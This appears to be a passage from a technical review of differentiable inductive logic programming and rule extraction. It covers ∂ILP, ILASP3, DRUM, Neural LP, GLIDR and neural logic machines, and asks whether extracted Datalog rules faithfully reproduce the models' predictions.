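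They argue that low success rates do little harm, because one can train 100 times and keep the run with the lowest training error. If one run in ten succeeds, the chance that all 100 fail is below 1 in 30,000. Choosing by training error is also safer for ∂ILP than for most networks, because ∂ILP can express only general rules and cannot memorise individual numbers.

The test for divisibility by three covered 7, 8 and 9. Evans and Grefenstette correctly say that the learned program works for integers of any size, but a reader establishes this by inspecting the program. A network with a fixed T would run out of steps on large enough integers, so the extracted program is more useful here than the network it came from.

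The choice of arithmetic for "and" affected training considerably, and multiplication usually worked best. Taking the minimum instead cut the success rate on `grandparent` from 96.5% to 61%, and the Łukasiewicz operator, max(0, x + y − 1), cut it to zero. The minimum sends no gradient to the larger input, and the Łukasiewicz operator sends none at all when the two inputs sum to less than one. On divisibility by five, however, the minimum did better than multiplication, succeeding in 35% of runs.

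Metagol, a classical ILP system, solved 17 of the 20 tasks within the same 24-hour limit and entered an infinite loop on the other three. Evans and Grefenstette caution that the two systems are not directly comparable, because Metagol's templates specify more, including the exact arrangement of variables. They regard the need for any template as the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own. They tried searching for templates automatically, but this required a large cluster of machines.

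### Mislabelled examples and ILASP3

To test how well ∂ILP tolerates mislabelled data, Evans and Grefenstette swapped the labels on a share of the positive and negative examples in six of the tasks and kept these errors fixed throughout training. With 10% of labels wrong, the mean squared error was 0.000 on four tasks, 0.005 on connectedness and 0.065 on `son`. With 20% wrong, it ranged from 0.005 on "less than" to 0.171 on `son`. The claim that ∂ILP copes with up to 20% mislabelled data therefore holds much better for some tasks than for others.

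They also wrote that traditional ILP systems cannot learn the intended rule if any example is mislabelled. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, set out to refute this with ILASP3. ILASP3 is a purely symbolic system that learns answer set programs, a kind of logic program that can express defaults and exceptions using "not". It searches for the rule set with the lowest total cost, where

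```
cost = length of the rules + penalties for the examples they get wrong
```

Misclassifying a few mislabeled examples then adds a smaller penalty than the extra rules needed to fit them. The penalties also correct for imbalance between positive and negative examples. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, each misclassified positive would add a penalty of 90 and each misclassified negative a penalty of 10, so the two groups would have equal total weight.

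Law and colleagues obtained the original data for five of the six tasks. On most of these five, ILASP3 did about as well as ∂ILP with up to 40% of labels wrong. This refutes the general claim about symbolic systems. However, the two systems searched different sets of possible rules, so we can't rank them precisely from this result.

When more than 50% of labels were wrong, ILASP3's error rose to nearly 100% on some tasks, while ∂ILP's stayed below 20% on list membership even with 90% wrong. Law and colleagues do not count this in ∂ILP's favour, because they argue that a good learner should learn the opposite concept when most labels are wrong. ILASP3 did this when it learned "greater than or equal to" from the reversed "less than" data. They suggest that ∂ILP may have been unable to express the opposite of list membership, since its rules lack negation. ∂ILP can learn an opposite concept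 that its rules can express. Evans and Grefenstette note that it learns odd numbers, with zero entropy, when every label for even numbers is reversed.

The mean squared errors of ILASP3 and ∂ILP are also hard to compare because the two systems produce different kinds of output. ILASP3 produces definite rules, so each prediction is right or wrong and the error is the share of wrong ones. The figures for ∂ILP come from the weighted network, which can output values between 0 and 1. A network that gives every true fact 0.6 and every false one 0.4 has an error of 0.16, even though all its answers are right at a cut-off of 0.5. The graphs therefore compare a symbolic rule set with a network, and don't show how ∂ILP's extracted programs would have performed. Extraction most needs testing on noisy data, because the weight is then less likely to settle on one pair of clauses.

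### Memory limits

∂ILP has to compute every pair's conclusions for every possible fact. By Evans and Grefenstette's estimate, the intermediate results of the "and" operation alone require

```
3 × n × |C| × (number of pairs)     numbers, where n is at most |P| × |C|² + 1
```

Here |C| is the number of named things, |P| is the number of predicates, and n is the number of possible facts. The example with four points needs about 184,000 numbers. With 100 points, the same template needs 2.8 billion numbers, or about 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. With 1,000 points, it needs about 11 terabytes.

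∂ILP allows predicates to have at most two arguments, because a predicate with three would make n grow with the cube of |C|. Evans and Grefenstette could not test ∂ILP on the larger standard ILP datasets, such as Mutagenesis, and they name a chess-strategy problem that Metagol can solve but ∂ILP cannot represent. ILASP3 has a related problem because it also lists every possible rule before it starts.

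### Learning without templates

Later systems, such as dNL-ILP (Payani and Fekri, 2019) and the logical neural networks that Sen and colleagues applied to ILP in 2022, tried to remove the templates, change the logical operators, or both. *ANDRE* cites these two systems to support its claim that product-based operators are accurate when inputs are plainly true or false. It also groups logical neural networks with systems whose operators have trainable parameters and are therefore somewhat harder to interpret. If training changes what "and" means, a rule printed with an ordinary "and" leaves out part of what the network computes.

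*Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) presents DFOL (DFORL in later work), a system that lists possible conditions rather than whole rules. To learn `grandparent` from `mother` and `father` with the variables X, Y and Z, it starts from 17 possible atoms, such as `mother(X,Z)`. It then substitutes people for the variables in every allowed way. Each substitution becomes a row in a table, with a 1 or 0 for each atom and a label for whether X is Y's grandparent.

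The network learns a matrix with one row per rule and one column per atom. A row with 0.5 for `mother(X,Z)` and 0.5 for `mother(Z,Y)` stands for a rule with those two conditions. The rule applies when the weighted sum s of its true conditions reaches 1:

```
in the logic program:   1 if s ≥ 1, otherwise 0
in the network:         1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − 1)))
```

The constant γ sets how steep the network's curve is. Penalty terms encourage the weights in each row to sum to one and every head variable to appear in the body, and they discourage extra variables that occur only once.

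Gao and colleagues say the trained parameters can be decoded into precise logic programs. The matrix is easier to interpret than an ordinary layer of weights, but the decoded program doesn't necessarily match the network. When all of a rule's conditions hold and its weights sum to exactly one, the program counts the conclusion as true, while the network gives it a value of 0.5. If two such rules apply, the network's "or" raises the value to 0.75, but the program's conclusion stays the same. Uneven weights also make the matrix harder to decode. If a row has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, dropping the condition with the smallest weight gives a more general rule than the matrix encodes, while keeping it makes that condition strictly necessary even though it has little effect in the network.

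Recursion creates another difference. ∂ILP trains through T steps of reasoning, so a recursive rule has to work with the network's own earlier conclusions. DFOL trains on a single step and takes the truth of recursive conditions from the data. ANDRE uses the same kind of table for the standard ILP tasks, and two of the rules it extracts for even numbers show what can happen:

```
even(X) ← zero(X)
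even(X) ← successor(Y,X), not even(Y)
```

These rules are correct if the even numbers are already known. But plain forward chaining, with "not" checked against the facts derived so far, would derive `even(1)` on its first pass, because `even(0)` is not yet among them. Anyone who deploys the rules as the model has to separately supply a procedure that settles each number before moving on to the next.

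### Precise on the data, sound for the model

For a DFORL rule, "sound" can mean precise on the data. Soundness for the model depends instead on what the network predicts, so a perfectly precise rule is unsound for a network that misses some of the rule's true conclusions.

ANDRE reports the figures needed to calculate precision. For one rule about grandparents, which goes through two mothers, 225 training samples satisfied the body and the head was labeled true in 223 of them, a precision of 99.1%. This is a good result if the goal is to find true rules, but checking soundness, even on this one dataset, would mean counting how many of the 225 samples the network itself predicts the head for.

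### Uncertain inputs and noisy labels in ANDRE

ANDRE was designed mainly to handle conditions that are only probably true. If a rule has five conditions, each with a value of 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.33, so the rule seems to fail even though every condition probably holds. ANDRE replaces the product with a weighted average that puts nearly all the weight on the smallest value, which here gives 0.8. It handles "or" the same way, but with nearly all the weight on the largest value. As a result, long chains of soft reasoning drift less from the discrete program.

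The paper includes a proof that its "or" can approximate the maximum more closely than the product version does. The proof relies on the product version falling below the maximum, which is wrong. For two inputs of 0.6, the product version gives 0.84, and according to a later passage in the paper, it tends to overestimate. Still, on artificial data with uncertain inputs, replacing the paper's operators with products lowered average accuracy from 0.92 to 0.76.

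On ten standard ILP tasks, *ANDRE* reports 100% accuracy for the programs extracted from both ANDRE and DFORL. These scores measure the extracted rules rather than the network, so they are the right kind of evidence for anyone who plans to deploy the rules. The results table is less reliable as a comparison with ∂ILP. It lists a score of zero for ∂ILP on even numbers, but Evans and Grefenstette report success in all 200 runs of one version of that task and nearly half the runs of another.

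On three artificial tasks with mislabelled data, ANDRE's average accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.75, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for DFORL. ANDRE also recovered 9 of the 14 rules that had generated the data, so extraction can find correct rules despite bad labels. However, the network itself may not have been following those rules, because it could have partly fitted the bad labels.

ANDRE's extraction procedure could produce rules that don't match what the network learned. The network holds three weights for each possible condition, for including, negating and excluding it. Extraction keeps the option with the largest weight if the entropy of the three is below a limit, which is 0.4 for clean data and 0.8 for noisy data. Otherwise it leaves the condition out. Weights of 0.51 for including a condition, 0.49 for negating it and 0 for excluding it have an entropy of 0.69, so extraction would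 drop the condition on clean data but put it in the rule on noisy data. The network's value for that condition would be about 0.5 whether the condition was true or false, so the printed rule would require a condition that has almost no effect on the network's output. The paper acknowledges that extraction may be sensitive in borderline cases, but its accuracy scores and counts of recovered rules do not measure how often the printed rules and the network disagree in those cases.

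## Do rules taken from knowledge-graph models reproduce their predictions?

The rules extracted from Neural LP and DRUM, two influential systems that learn rules from knowledge graphs, mostly don't reproduce the models' predictions. On standard benchmarks, the rules from Neural LP often derive less than 3% of the facts that the model predicts, and those from DRUM derive less than 7%. This happens because both models count the pieces of evidence for a prediction, which a Datalog rule cannot do. Researchers have built versions without counting whose rules match their predictions exactly, but these versions are much less accurate on some benchmarks.

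### Filling the gaps in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a large collection of facts, each of which links two named things, or entities. Even the largest graphs leave out many true facts, and knowledge-graph completion is the task of predicting them. Suppose a graph records that Uber has an office in New York and that New York is in the United States, but not that Uber has an office in the United States. One rule fills this gap and many others like it:

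```
officeInCountry(X,Y) ← officeInCity(X,Z), cityInCountry(Z,Y)
```

This is a chain rule, meaning its conditions form a path from X through Z to Y. Longer chains pass through more entities. Neural LP and DRUM learn chain rules.

Chain rules apply to entities that were not in the training data. Embedding methods, the main alternative, learn a list of numbers for each entity and have nothing to go on when a new one appears. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* describes a test in which the training and test entities did not overlap. On WN18, a graph of relations between English words, Neural LP ranked the missing answer in its top ten for 94.49% of queries, while the embedding method TransE managed 0.01%. On a harder set of general facts from Freebase, the figures were 27.97% and 0.53%. (WN18 is easy because many of its relations also appear in reverse.)

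Those percentages measure a ranking of candidate answers, whereas a Datalog program either derives a fact or does not. Comparing the two requires choosing a threshold and counting every fact that scores above it as a prediction.

### How the models follow chains

For each relation, both systems hold a table (an adjacency matrix) of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every entity. The table for `contact` has a 1 in Alice's row and Bob's column if Alice has been in contact with Bob. Multiplying two tables follows one relation and then the other:

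```
(M_contact × M_diagnose)[alice, flu]
    =  sum over all Z of  contact(alice,Z) · diagnose(Z,flu)
```

Every person who has been in contact with Alice and has flu adds 1 to this sum, so the result is the number of such people, not just a yes or no. Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), who extended Neural LP to queries with several correct answers, state the general principle that each entry of the product counts the distinct paths that follow the given sequence of relations.

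To learn which relations to chain together, the models replace each table with a weighted sum of all the tables. For chains of two steps,

```
score table  =  (a1·M_contact + a2·M_diagnose + …)
              × (b1·M_contact + b2·M_diagnose + …)
```

Gradient descent adjusts the weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every possible chain. The term for `contact` followed by `diagnose` is a1·b2·(M_contact × M_diagnose), and the number in front, a1·b2, is the confidence of the rule

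```
diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,Z), diagnose(Z,Y)
```

Extraction computes these products and keeps the rules with high confidence. The model gives each possible fact a score:

```
score of a fact  =  sum over all chain rules of
                    (rule's confidence × number of paths that satisfy it)
```

In words, the Neural LP paper describes the score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply the fact, which would count each rule once however many paths satisfied it. But the paper's matrix formula counts a rule once for each path that satisfies it.

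The confidences are also easy to misread because, for its published examples, the paper divides each rule's confidence by the highest confidence for the same relation. The top rule therefore always shows 1.00. One rule with that score implies that a person married in every place inside their own country. Its score means only that no other rule for marriage locations has more weight.

Both systems can also learn chains shorter than the maximum. Neural LP uses extra weights to mix the results of earlier steps, while DRUM adds an identity relation that links every entity to itself, so a step can remain at the same entity.

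### Why DRUM uses several sub-models

DRUM's main change was to add together several products like the one above, which Wang and colleagues call sub-models. A single product has trouble learning two separate rules for the same relation. Suppose that X is Y's uncle if X is the brother of Y's father, or if X is the husband of Y's aunt. A single product has to put weight on both `brother` and `husband` at the first step, and on both `father` and `aunt` at the second. If all four weights are 0.5, four rules have a confidence of 0.25:

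```
uncle(X,Y) ← brother(X,Z), father(Z,Y)
uncle(X,Y) ← husband(X,Z), aunt(Z,Y)
uncle(X,Y) ← brother(X,Z), aunt(Z,Y)
uncle(X,Y) ← husband(X,Z), father(Z,Y)
```

The third rule is unreliable, because the brother of Y's aunt may be Y's father. *DRUM* proves that a single product cannot avoid this mixing. If it learns two equally long rules with no condition in common, it also learns at least one mixture of them with at least as much confidence as the weaker rule. With two sub-models, one can learn the brother of a father and the other the husband of an aunt, and the mixtures get no weight.

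This makes the rules more accurate, but the extraction was already correct. A single-product model adds 0.25 to the score for every aunt's brother, so a list that includes the false rule describes the model correctly.

### One contact or two?

Wang and colleagues use a tiny DRUM model to show how counting affects the extracted rules. It has one sub-model and two steps. The first step puts a weight of 1 on `contact`, the second puts a weight of 1 on `diagnose`, and all other weights are zero. The prediction threshold is 1.5.

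The score for `diagnose(alice,flu)` is then the number of flu patients Alice has been in contact with. A score of 1 is too low for the model to predict that Alice has flu, but a score of 2 is enough.

Only the chain rule shown earlier, `contact` followed by `diagnose`, has any weight. Its confidence is 1 × 1 = 1. Extraction keeps every rule whose confidence is above an extraction threshold, which can differ from the prediction threshold. The table shows the outcome for extraction thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5.

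| Flu patients among Alice's contacts | Model's score | Does the model predict flu? | Do rules extracted at 1.5 derive flu? | Do rules extracted at 0.5 derive flu? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 2 | yes | no | yes |

Any threshold of 1 or more, such as 1.5, yields no rules, so nothing explains the model's prediction of flu when Alice has two infected contacts. Any threshold below 1, such as 0.5, yields the chain rule, which is unsound because it derives flu from a single infected contact even though the model does not.

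For an auditor who searches the rules for anything that permits a forbidden payment, the empty program is the more dangerous result.

### A guarantee of soundness and a limit on completeness

Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that rules extracted from Neural LP are sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold, and Wang and colleagues prove the same for DRUM. This holds because a fact's score is a sum of terms that are never negative. If a rule's confidence is above the prediction threshold, a single path through that rule is enough for the model to predict the fact, and further evidence cannot lower the score. Soundness is not guaranteed with a lower extraction threshold, and both papers give models whose extracted rules are then unsound.

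No threshold can guarantee completeness. Both papers include a proof that, for some models, no Datalog program of any kind is faithful. The argument works for the diagnosis model too. Suppose that a faithful program exists, and that Alice has been in contact with Bob and Carol, who both have flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu, so some rule in the program must derive it. Now replace Carol's name with Bob's in every fact. Alice is left with one infected contact, her score drops to 1, and the model no longer predicts flu. But the rule still derives it, because wherever it used Carol it can now use Bob. Datalog has no way to require that two variables stand for different people. The program therefore derives something the model does not predict, so it cannot be faithful after all. (A rule could mention Carol by name, but a finite program can name only finitely many people, and the argument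 can use someone else.)

Extracted rules also miss predictions because the model adds up the scores of different rules. If living in a country and being born there each contribute 0.3 to a prediction of citizenship, and the threshold is 0.5, extraction drops both rules, but the model still predicts citizenship for anyone who meets both conditions. Datalog can express this with a single rule that contains both conditions. The standard extraction procedures miss such rules because they list only single chains.

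Extraction can even miss a rule that is a single chain. Suppose that a two-step DRUM model is learning `link`, and that each step puts 0.5 on `edge` and 0.5 on the identity relation. Given `edge(a,b)`, the model can reach `b` from `a` in two ways, by applying `edge` and then identity or the reverse. Each way contributes 0.25, so `link(a,b)` scores 0.5. DRUM's extraction procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, takes the larger of the two values as the rule's confidence, which is 0.25. If the thresholds for prediction and extraction are both 0.4, the model predicts `link(a,b)` but extraction yields no rules, even though `link(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)` would be sound. Neural LP's procedure has a similar weakness, because it scores each way of arriving at a rule separately.

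All these results compare the model with one pass of the rules. The diagnosis rule is recursive, so forward chaining would go on to derive the diagnosis for the contacts of Alice's contacts. A faithful program still matches the model after several passes, but only if the model is also rerun on its own predictions.

### How much of the model the rules explain

To find out how incomplete the rules are in practice, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on twelve benchmark datasets, four each from Freebase (FB15K-237), WordNet (WN18RR) and NELL-995, a collection of facts gathered from the web. The rules could have up to three conditions. For each model, they set both thresholds to the same value, which keeps as many rules as possible while still guaranteeing soundness.

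On the Freebase and NELL-995 datasets, the rules often derived less than 3% of the predicted facts. On WordNet, they typically derived between 5% and 30%. The share depended heavily on the threshold. On the four Freebase datasets, it was 0.97% to 4.2% at a threshold of 0.001, 0.09% to 0.21% at 0.01, and zero at 0.5.

The rules are lost because each confidence is a product of many small numbers. In a three-step Neural LP model, it is the product of seven weights, three for the relations and four for how the model combines its steps. If all seven were 0.5, the confidence would be about 0.008, and a threshold of 0.01 would remove the rule. The model could still predict a fact that two such paths supported.

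Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DRUM, using the same twelve benchmarks and rules with up to two conditions. At four thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1, the rules never derived more than 6.25% of the predicted facts, and in several cases none. DRUM's extra sub-models therefore did not solve the problem of incompleteness.

These percentages are strong evidence against using the extracted rules as explanations, since more than nine in ten of DRUM's predictions did not follow from any extracted rule. However, they evaluate the published extraction procedures, not the best possible Datalog program. A better procedure could recover rules that combine several chains, or chains whose confidence the current procedures underestimate. The results do not distinguish these losses from those that counting makes unavoidable.

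### Models that cannot count

One repair is to change the model so that Datalog can describe it. Tena Cucala and colleagues' max-Neural-LP replaces every sum in the model with a maximum. A fact's score is then the confidence of the strongest single rule that derives it, regardless of how many paths or other rules support it:

```
Neural LP:      score = sum over rules of (confidence × number of paths)
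max-Neural-LP:  score = largest confidence of any rule with at least one path
```

A fact's score now exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one rule with confidence above the threshold derives it. Extraction at the same threshold keeps exactly those rules, so the extracted program is faithful. However, the model can no longer require two infected contacts before predicting flu. Either one infected contact is enough, or contacts don't affect the prediction.

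This loss did little harm to Neural LP's overall performance as measured by F1. That score combines precision (the share of predicted facts that are true) with recall (the share of true facts that the model predicts). Tena Cucala and colleagues found that F1 rose on 11 of the 12 benchmarks and fell only from 16.3% to 16.1% on the other. Some gains were large, such as from 12.3% to 60.7% on one NELL-995 dataset. The results for accuracy, the share of test facts that the model classified correctly, were more mixed. Accuracy rose on nine benchmarks but dropped from 48.4% to 26.8% on one WordNet dataset and from 46.0% to 17.0% on another. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because the test sets held equal numbers of true and false facts, so neither version was much use on those two datasets, and max-Neural-LP was clearly worse.

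Wang and colleagues applied the idea to DRUM in two stages. SMDRUM takes the maximum within each sub-model but still adds the sub-models together, so it can combine evidence of different kinds but cannot count paths of the same kind. MMDRUM takes the maximum everywhere, so each prediction must rest on a single chain.

| Condition the model has to learn | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
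| Has been in contact with a flu patient | yes | yes | yes |
| Was born in a country and also lives there | yes | yes | no |
| Has been in contact with two flu patients | yes | no | no |

MMDRUM's rules are the easiest to extract. A program that contains every chain rule with a confidence above the prediction threshold is faithful, and computing it took less than three minutes on every benchmark. SMDRUM also always has a faithful program, but computing it can take exponential time because every combination of chains across the sub-models is a potential rule. In the experiment on family relations, Wang and colleagues ran SMDRUM's extraction for a fixed time and used the rules found by then.

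The next table gives the accuracy of all four models in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The figures for Freebase, NELL-995 and WordNet are averages over the four datasets from each source.

| Benchmark | Neural LP | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 65% | 58% | 54% | 54% |
| NELL-995 | 66% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| WordNet | 56% | 75% | 67% | 58% |
| Family relations | 94% | 90% | 90% | 93% |

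Requiring an exact match between model and rules lowers accuracy on some datasets but not others. On family relations, MMDRUM was slightly more accurate than DRUM. On WordNet, it was 17 percentage points less accurate, mostly because it predicted many more false facts. On one of the WordNet datasets, 99.4% of DRUM's predictions were true, compared with 50.0% of SMDRUM's and 37.0% of MMDRUM's, while all three found between 28% and 30% of the true facts. DRUM apparently avoided false predictions by adding up evidence, and chain rules can't describe a model that does this.

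Wang and colleagues call the restricted models' performance competitive, which is fair for most of the Freebase and NELL-995 datasets but less so for WordNet. Someone who needs faithful rules would have to measure the loss in performance on their own data before choosing MMDRUM.

### Rules that can count

The other repair keeps DRUM as it is and extends the rule language. Wang and colleagues add inequalities, which allow a rule to require that two variables stand for different entities. The diagnosis model then has a faithful program with one rule:

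```
diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,V), contact(X,W), V ≠ W,
                diagnose(V,Y), diagnose(W,Y)
```

They call this a multipath rule because its body needs several separate paths from X to Y. The rule treats two names as two people, so if a hospital has entered the same patient as both Bob and Robert, the rule and the model each count him twice.

Any DRUM model has a faithful program of multipath rules. This may seem surprising, because the number of paths in a graph has no limit while a rule has to be finite. But a rule never needs to count beyond the point at which the model's prediction is certain. If a chain of two or more conditions has a confidence φ and the prediction threshold is β, that point comes at

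```
number of paths needed  =  (β / φ, rounded down) + 1
```

In the diagnosis model, the rule needs two paths, which is 1.5 rounded down plus 1. With more typical weights, such as a confidence of 0.008 and a threshold of 0.1, it needs 13. A two-step rule would then list 13 people and state for each of the 78 pairs that the two are not the same person. Other rules would combine fewer paths of this kind with paths of other kinds. Wang and colleagues doubt the method is practical for full models because there can be so many combinations.

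They therefore offer a version that needs less computation and works on a single dataset. For each fact the model predicts, it finds the paths that support the fact and writes a multipath rule that requires those paths. The resulting program derives exactly the model's predictions on that dataset, and its rules are sound on every other dataset too. The extraction took less than three minutes on each benchmark. The rules can explain decisions the model has already made, so a doctor could see which contacts led to Alice's diagnosis. But if someone adds a patient to the graph, the model may predict a diagnosis that no existing rule derives, and the extraction has to run again.

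*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, from August 2025, also uses Datalog with inequalities, in this case to describe certain graph neural networks. In its experiments, performance fell slightly or even improved when the networks were restricted so that adding facts never removed a prediction.

### Ratings by people

*DRUM* reports a small experiment in which two computer science students judged rules for three family relations without knowing which system had produced which list. The table shows how many rules came before the first one they marked as wrong.

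| Relation | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| `father` | 2 | 5 |
| `sister` | 3 | 10 |
| `uncle` | 6 | 6 |

This supports the paper's claim that extra sub-models keep false mixtures out of the top rules, although two readers and three relations are weak evidence. It does not test whether the rules match the model.

For example, one of MMDRUM's ten highest-scoring rules on the family data was

```
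uncle(X,Y) ← brother(X,Z), uncle(Z,Y)
```

The rule that the brother of a child's uncle is also the child's uncle fails when the brother is the child's father, though many readers would accept it at first because it is often true. Because MMDRUM's rules are sound for the model, the model must make the same mistake and predict that a father is his own child's uncle whenever the graph records him as the brother of the child's uncle. The rule is therefore a correct and useful description of a fault in the model, even though a careful reader would mark it as wrong.

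Wei and colleagues proposed saturation, a more systematic measure of rule quality. One version is the share of a relation's known facts that a given chain can account for. If 40% of the uncles in a graph are brothers of fathers, the chain `brother`, `father` has a saturation of 40% for `uncle`. Saturation doesn't require human raters, but it depends only on the graph and the rule, so a rule can have a saturation of 100% even if the model gives it no weight.

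### Extraction from GLIDR

*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) learns rules that can branch and contain loops, so they can express conditions that no single chain can. Each pair of variables in a rule has a slot for one relation, with a softmax over all candidate relations, including one that stands for "no condition". To check a possible fact, GLIDR keeps a scored list of candidate entities for each variable and repeatedly lowers the scores of those that don't fit the neighbouring variables.

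Johnson and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of extracting rules from Neural LP and DRUM to path counting, and they designed GLIDR partly to avoid it. GLIDR cannot count once each slot holds a single relation, because no entity's value can go above 1. Before then, it can still count to some extent. If `contact` has a weight of 0.3 in a slot and the other weights contribute nothing, one matching person gives a value of 0.3 and three give 0.9. The weighted network can therefore produce different results for one contact and three, while its extracted rule produces the same result for both.

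Instead of keeping only the relation with the largest weight in each slot, Johnson and colleagues mainly kept the top relations up to a fixed share of the weight and joined them with "or". One rule for nieces came out as

```
niece(X,Y) ← niece(X,Z), (aunt(Y,X) or uncle(Y,X)), brother(Y,Z)
```

The rule's last condition requires Y to be somebody's brother, so in practice the rule never applies to an aunt, though it appears to cover both aunts and uncles. Johnson and colleagues interpret it as a compromise between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts, which suggests that the network had not converged on either.

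They also measured how much performance drops when the extracted rules replace the weighted model, which most papers on these systems don't report. The scores they list for rival differentiable rule learners all come from the weighted models. For GLIDR, they trained ten models on each of three datasets and tested both the weighted networks and the extracted rules. The table gives the average share of queries for which the correct answer ranked first.

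| Dataset | Weighted network | Extracted rules | Discretisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations | 93.2% | 68.4% | 24.8 points |
| Kinship terms of the Alyawarra people in Australia | 73.5% | 61.7% | 11.8 points |
| Biomedical concepts (UMLS) | 87.8% | 71.2% | 16.6 points |

The extracted rules keep much of the network's performance, but they behave differently. On the family data, the network and the rules must have had different outcomes on at least 24.8% of the queries, and possibly many more, because some disagreements may have cancelled out. Some of the gap may come from ties, because an extracted rule gives most candidates a score of either 0 or 1, so many candidates tie, and GLIDR's evaluation breaks ties at random. The rules' results also varied much more between training runs than the networks' did. On the family data, the standard deviation was 4.75 points for the rules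 and 0.67 for the networks.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, GLIDR's average reciprocal ranks (1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on) are lower than its shares of first places, which is impossible under the usual definitions. On the family data, for instance, the two figures are 0.90 and 93.2%. Comparing the networks with their rules is probably still informative, because both used the same evaluation, but comparing GLIDR with other systems is not safe. Second, the tests ran the extracted rules through GLIDR's own procedure rather than an ordinary logic program. For rules that contain loops, that procedure can accept a fact that the rule does not derive, because it checks neighbouring variables in pairs without ensuring that one set of entities satisfies every condition at once.

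The extra flexibility also makes GLIDR slow. It has to test each candidate answer separately, and ranking the answers for FB15K-237 took about 40 hours on four A100 graphics processors. Its mean reciprocal rank on that dataset was 0.20, compared with 0.24 for Neural LP. Johnson and colleagues report no results there for extracted rules.

They tried different extraction methods, and none worked best for every rule. They suggest searching for the best extraction instead of relying on a fixed method. The result would depend on which of Zhou's two aims the search served: finding accurate rules to deploy, or finding rules that agree with the network even on the queries it gets wrong.

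## Can rules be recovered from neural logic machines and graph networks?

Researchers can recover rules from both kinds of network, but only from restricted versions. The original neural logic machine has no extraction procedure. In one set of experiments, a widely used type of graph network had no sound rules, even when its accuracy was close to perfect. Extraction becomes possible when neural logic machines use fixed logical operators and graph networks have no negative weights. These restrictions do little harm to performance on tasks that simple rules can solve, but they can do more on harder tasks and on data with exceptions.

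### Logic as operations on tables

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) presents a network that stores each predicate as a table of numbers between 0 and 1. A property such as `ground(X)` has one number for each object. A relation such as `on(X,Y)` has one for each ordered pair of different objects, and a predicate with three arguments has one for each triple. Each layer groups its predicates by their number of arguments, which is usually at most three.

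Three fixed operations let predicates from different groups combine. Expanding a predicate adds an argument that has no effect, which turns `ground(X)` into a table of pairs with the same shape as the table for `on(X,Y)`. Reducing a predicate removes its last argument by taking the largest value over all Y, which represents "there is some Y", and the smallest, which represents "for every Y". Permuting supplies the arguments in every order, so the next layer receives `on(Y,X)` as well as `on(X,Y)`.

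Small neural networks then do the work of "and", "or" and "not". In the blocks world, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, a block can move if it is not the ground and nothing is on top of it. The machine can permute and reduce `on` to obtain `covered(X)`, the largest value of `on(Y,X)` over all Y. With suitable weights, a single unit can then compute

```
moveable(X) = sigmoid( 5 − 10·ground(X) − 10·covered(X) )
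```

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.993 for an uncovered block and 0.007 or less for anything else. The machine applies the same weights to every object, so after training it can run on any number of objects that fits in memory.

### Small training problems, large test problems

Dong and colleagues trained neural logic machines on family trees with 20 people and graphs with 10 points, then tested them on trees with 100 people and graphs with 50 points. The machines scored 100% on all ten tasks, which included recognising grandparents, maternal great-uncles and points with exactly two outgoing edges.

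Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning for three further tasks that required a sequence of actions. This method rewards a network for completing the task instead of showing it the right action at each step. After training with up to 12 blocks, the machine solved every test problem with 50 blocks, in 84 moves on average. It also found shortest paths in larger graphs, and it sorted lists of 50 numbers after training on lists of 10 or fewer. The sorting result is less impressive than it sounds, because the machine receives a comparison of every pair of numbers, and Dong and colleagues point out that swapping out-of-order pairs at random would also sort the list.

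Only 40% of training runs reached the required standard in the blocks world, and 20% did so on the maternal great-uncle task, so the perfect scores come from the successful runs.

Success on much larger problems suggests that these machines learned something general. Dong and colleagues also prove that a large enough machine can carry out any set of non-recursive if-then rules. But the proof builds a network from given rules and doesn't show how to extract rules from a trained one. Dong and colleagues write that the learned rules are "implicitly encoded as weights" and leave extraction to future work. Tena Cucala and colleagues therefore class such models as black boxes that imitate Datalog reasoning.

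### Why the connectives are opaque

Training does not push the small networks towards a plain "and" or "or". Suppose a unit puts a weight of 2 on each of three conditions and subtracts 3 before applying the sigmoid. It outputs 0.27 if one condition holds, 0.73 if two hold and 0.95 if all three hold. If values above 0.5 count as true, the unit computes "at least two of the three", which takes three rules to write down. The same kind of unit with 20 conditions could compute "at least ten of the twenty", which takes 184,756 rules. In the machines that Dong and colleagues trained on family trees, a unit for a two-argument predicate in a middle layer has 64 inputs.

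Even those rules would lose information, because they would treat both 0.73 and 0.95 as "true", while the next layer receives the number itself and may respond differently to each.

Dong and colleagues could not check the rules by reading them, so they estimated accuracy by testing. One blocks-world machine solved all 100,000 random problems it was given, and from this they calculated 99.7% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.98%. Because the bound comes from random sampling, it applies only to problems drawn in the same way.

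### Differentiable Logic Machines

Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, keep the tables and the three operations but replace the small networks with fixed fuzzy operators. Each unit is either an "and" or an "or", usually with two inputs. A softmax over the available predicates chooses each input:

```
p   = weighted average of all available predicates
q   = another weighted average, with its own weights

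and:  p × q
or:   p + q − p × q
```

Some units negate one input by subtracting it from 1. Each softmax can also choose a constant ("always true" for an "and", "always false" for an "or"), which lets a unit pass the other input on unchanged.

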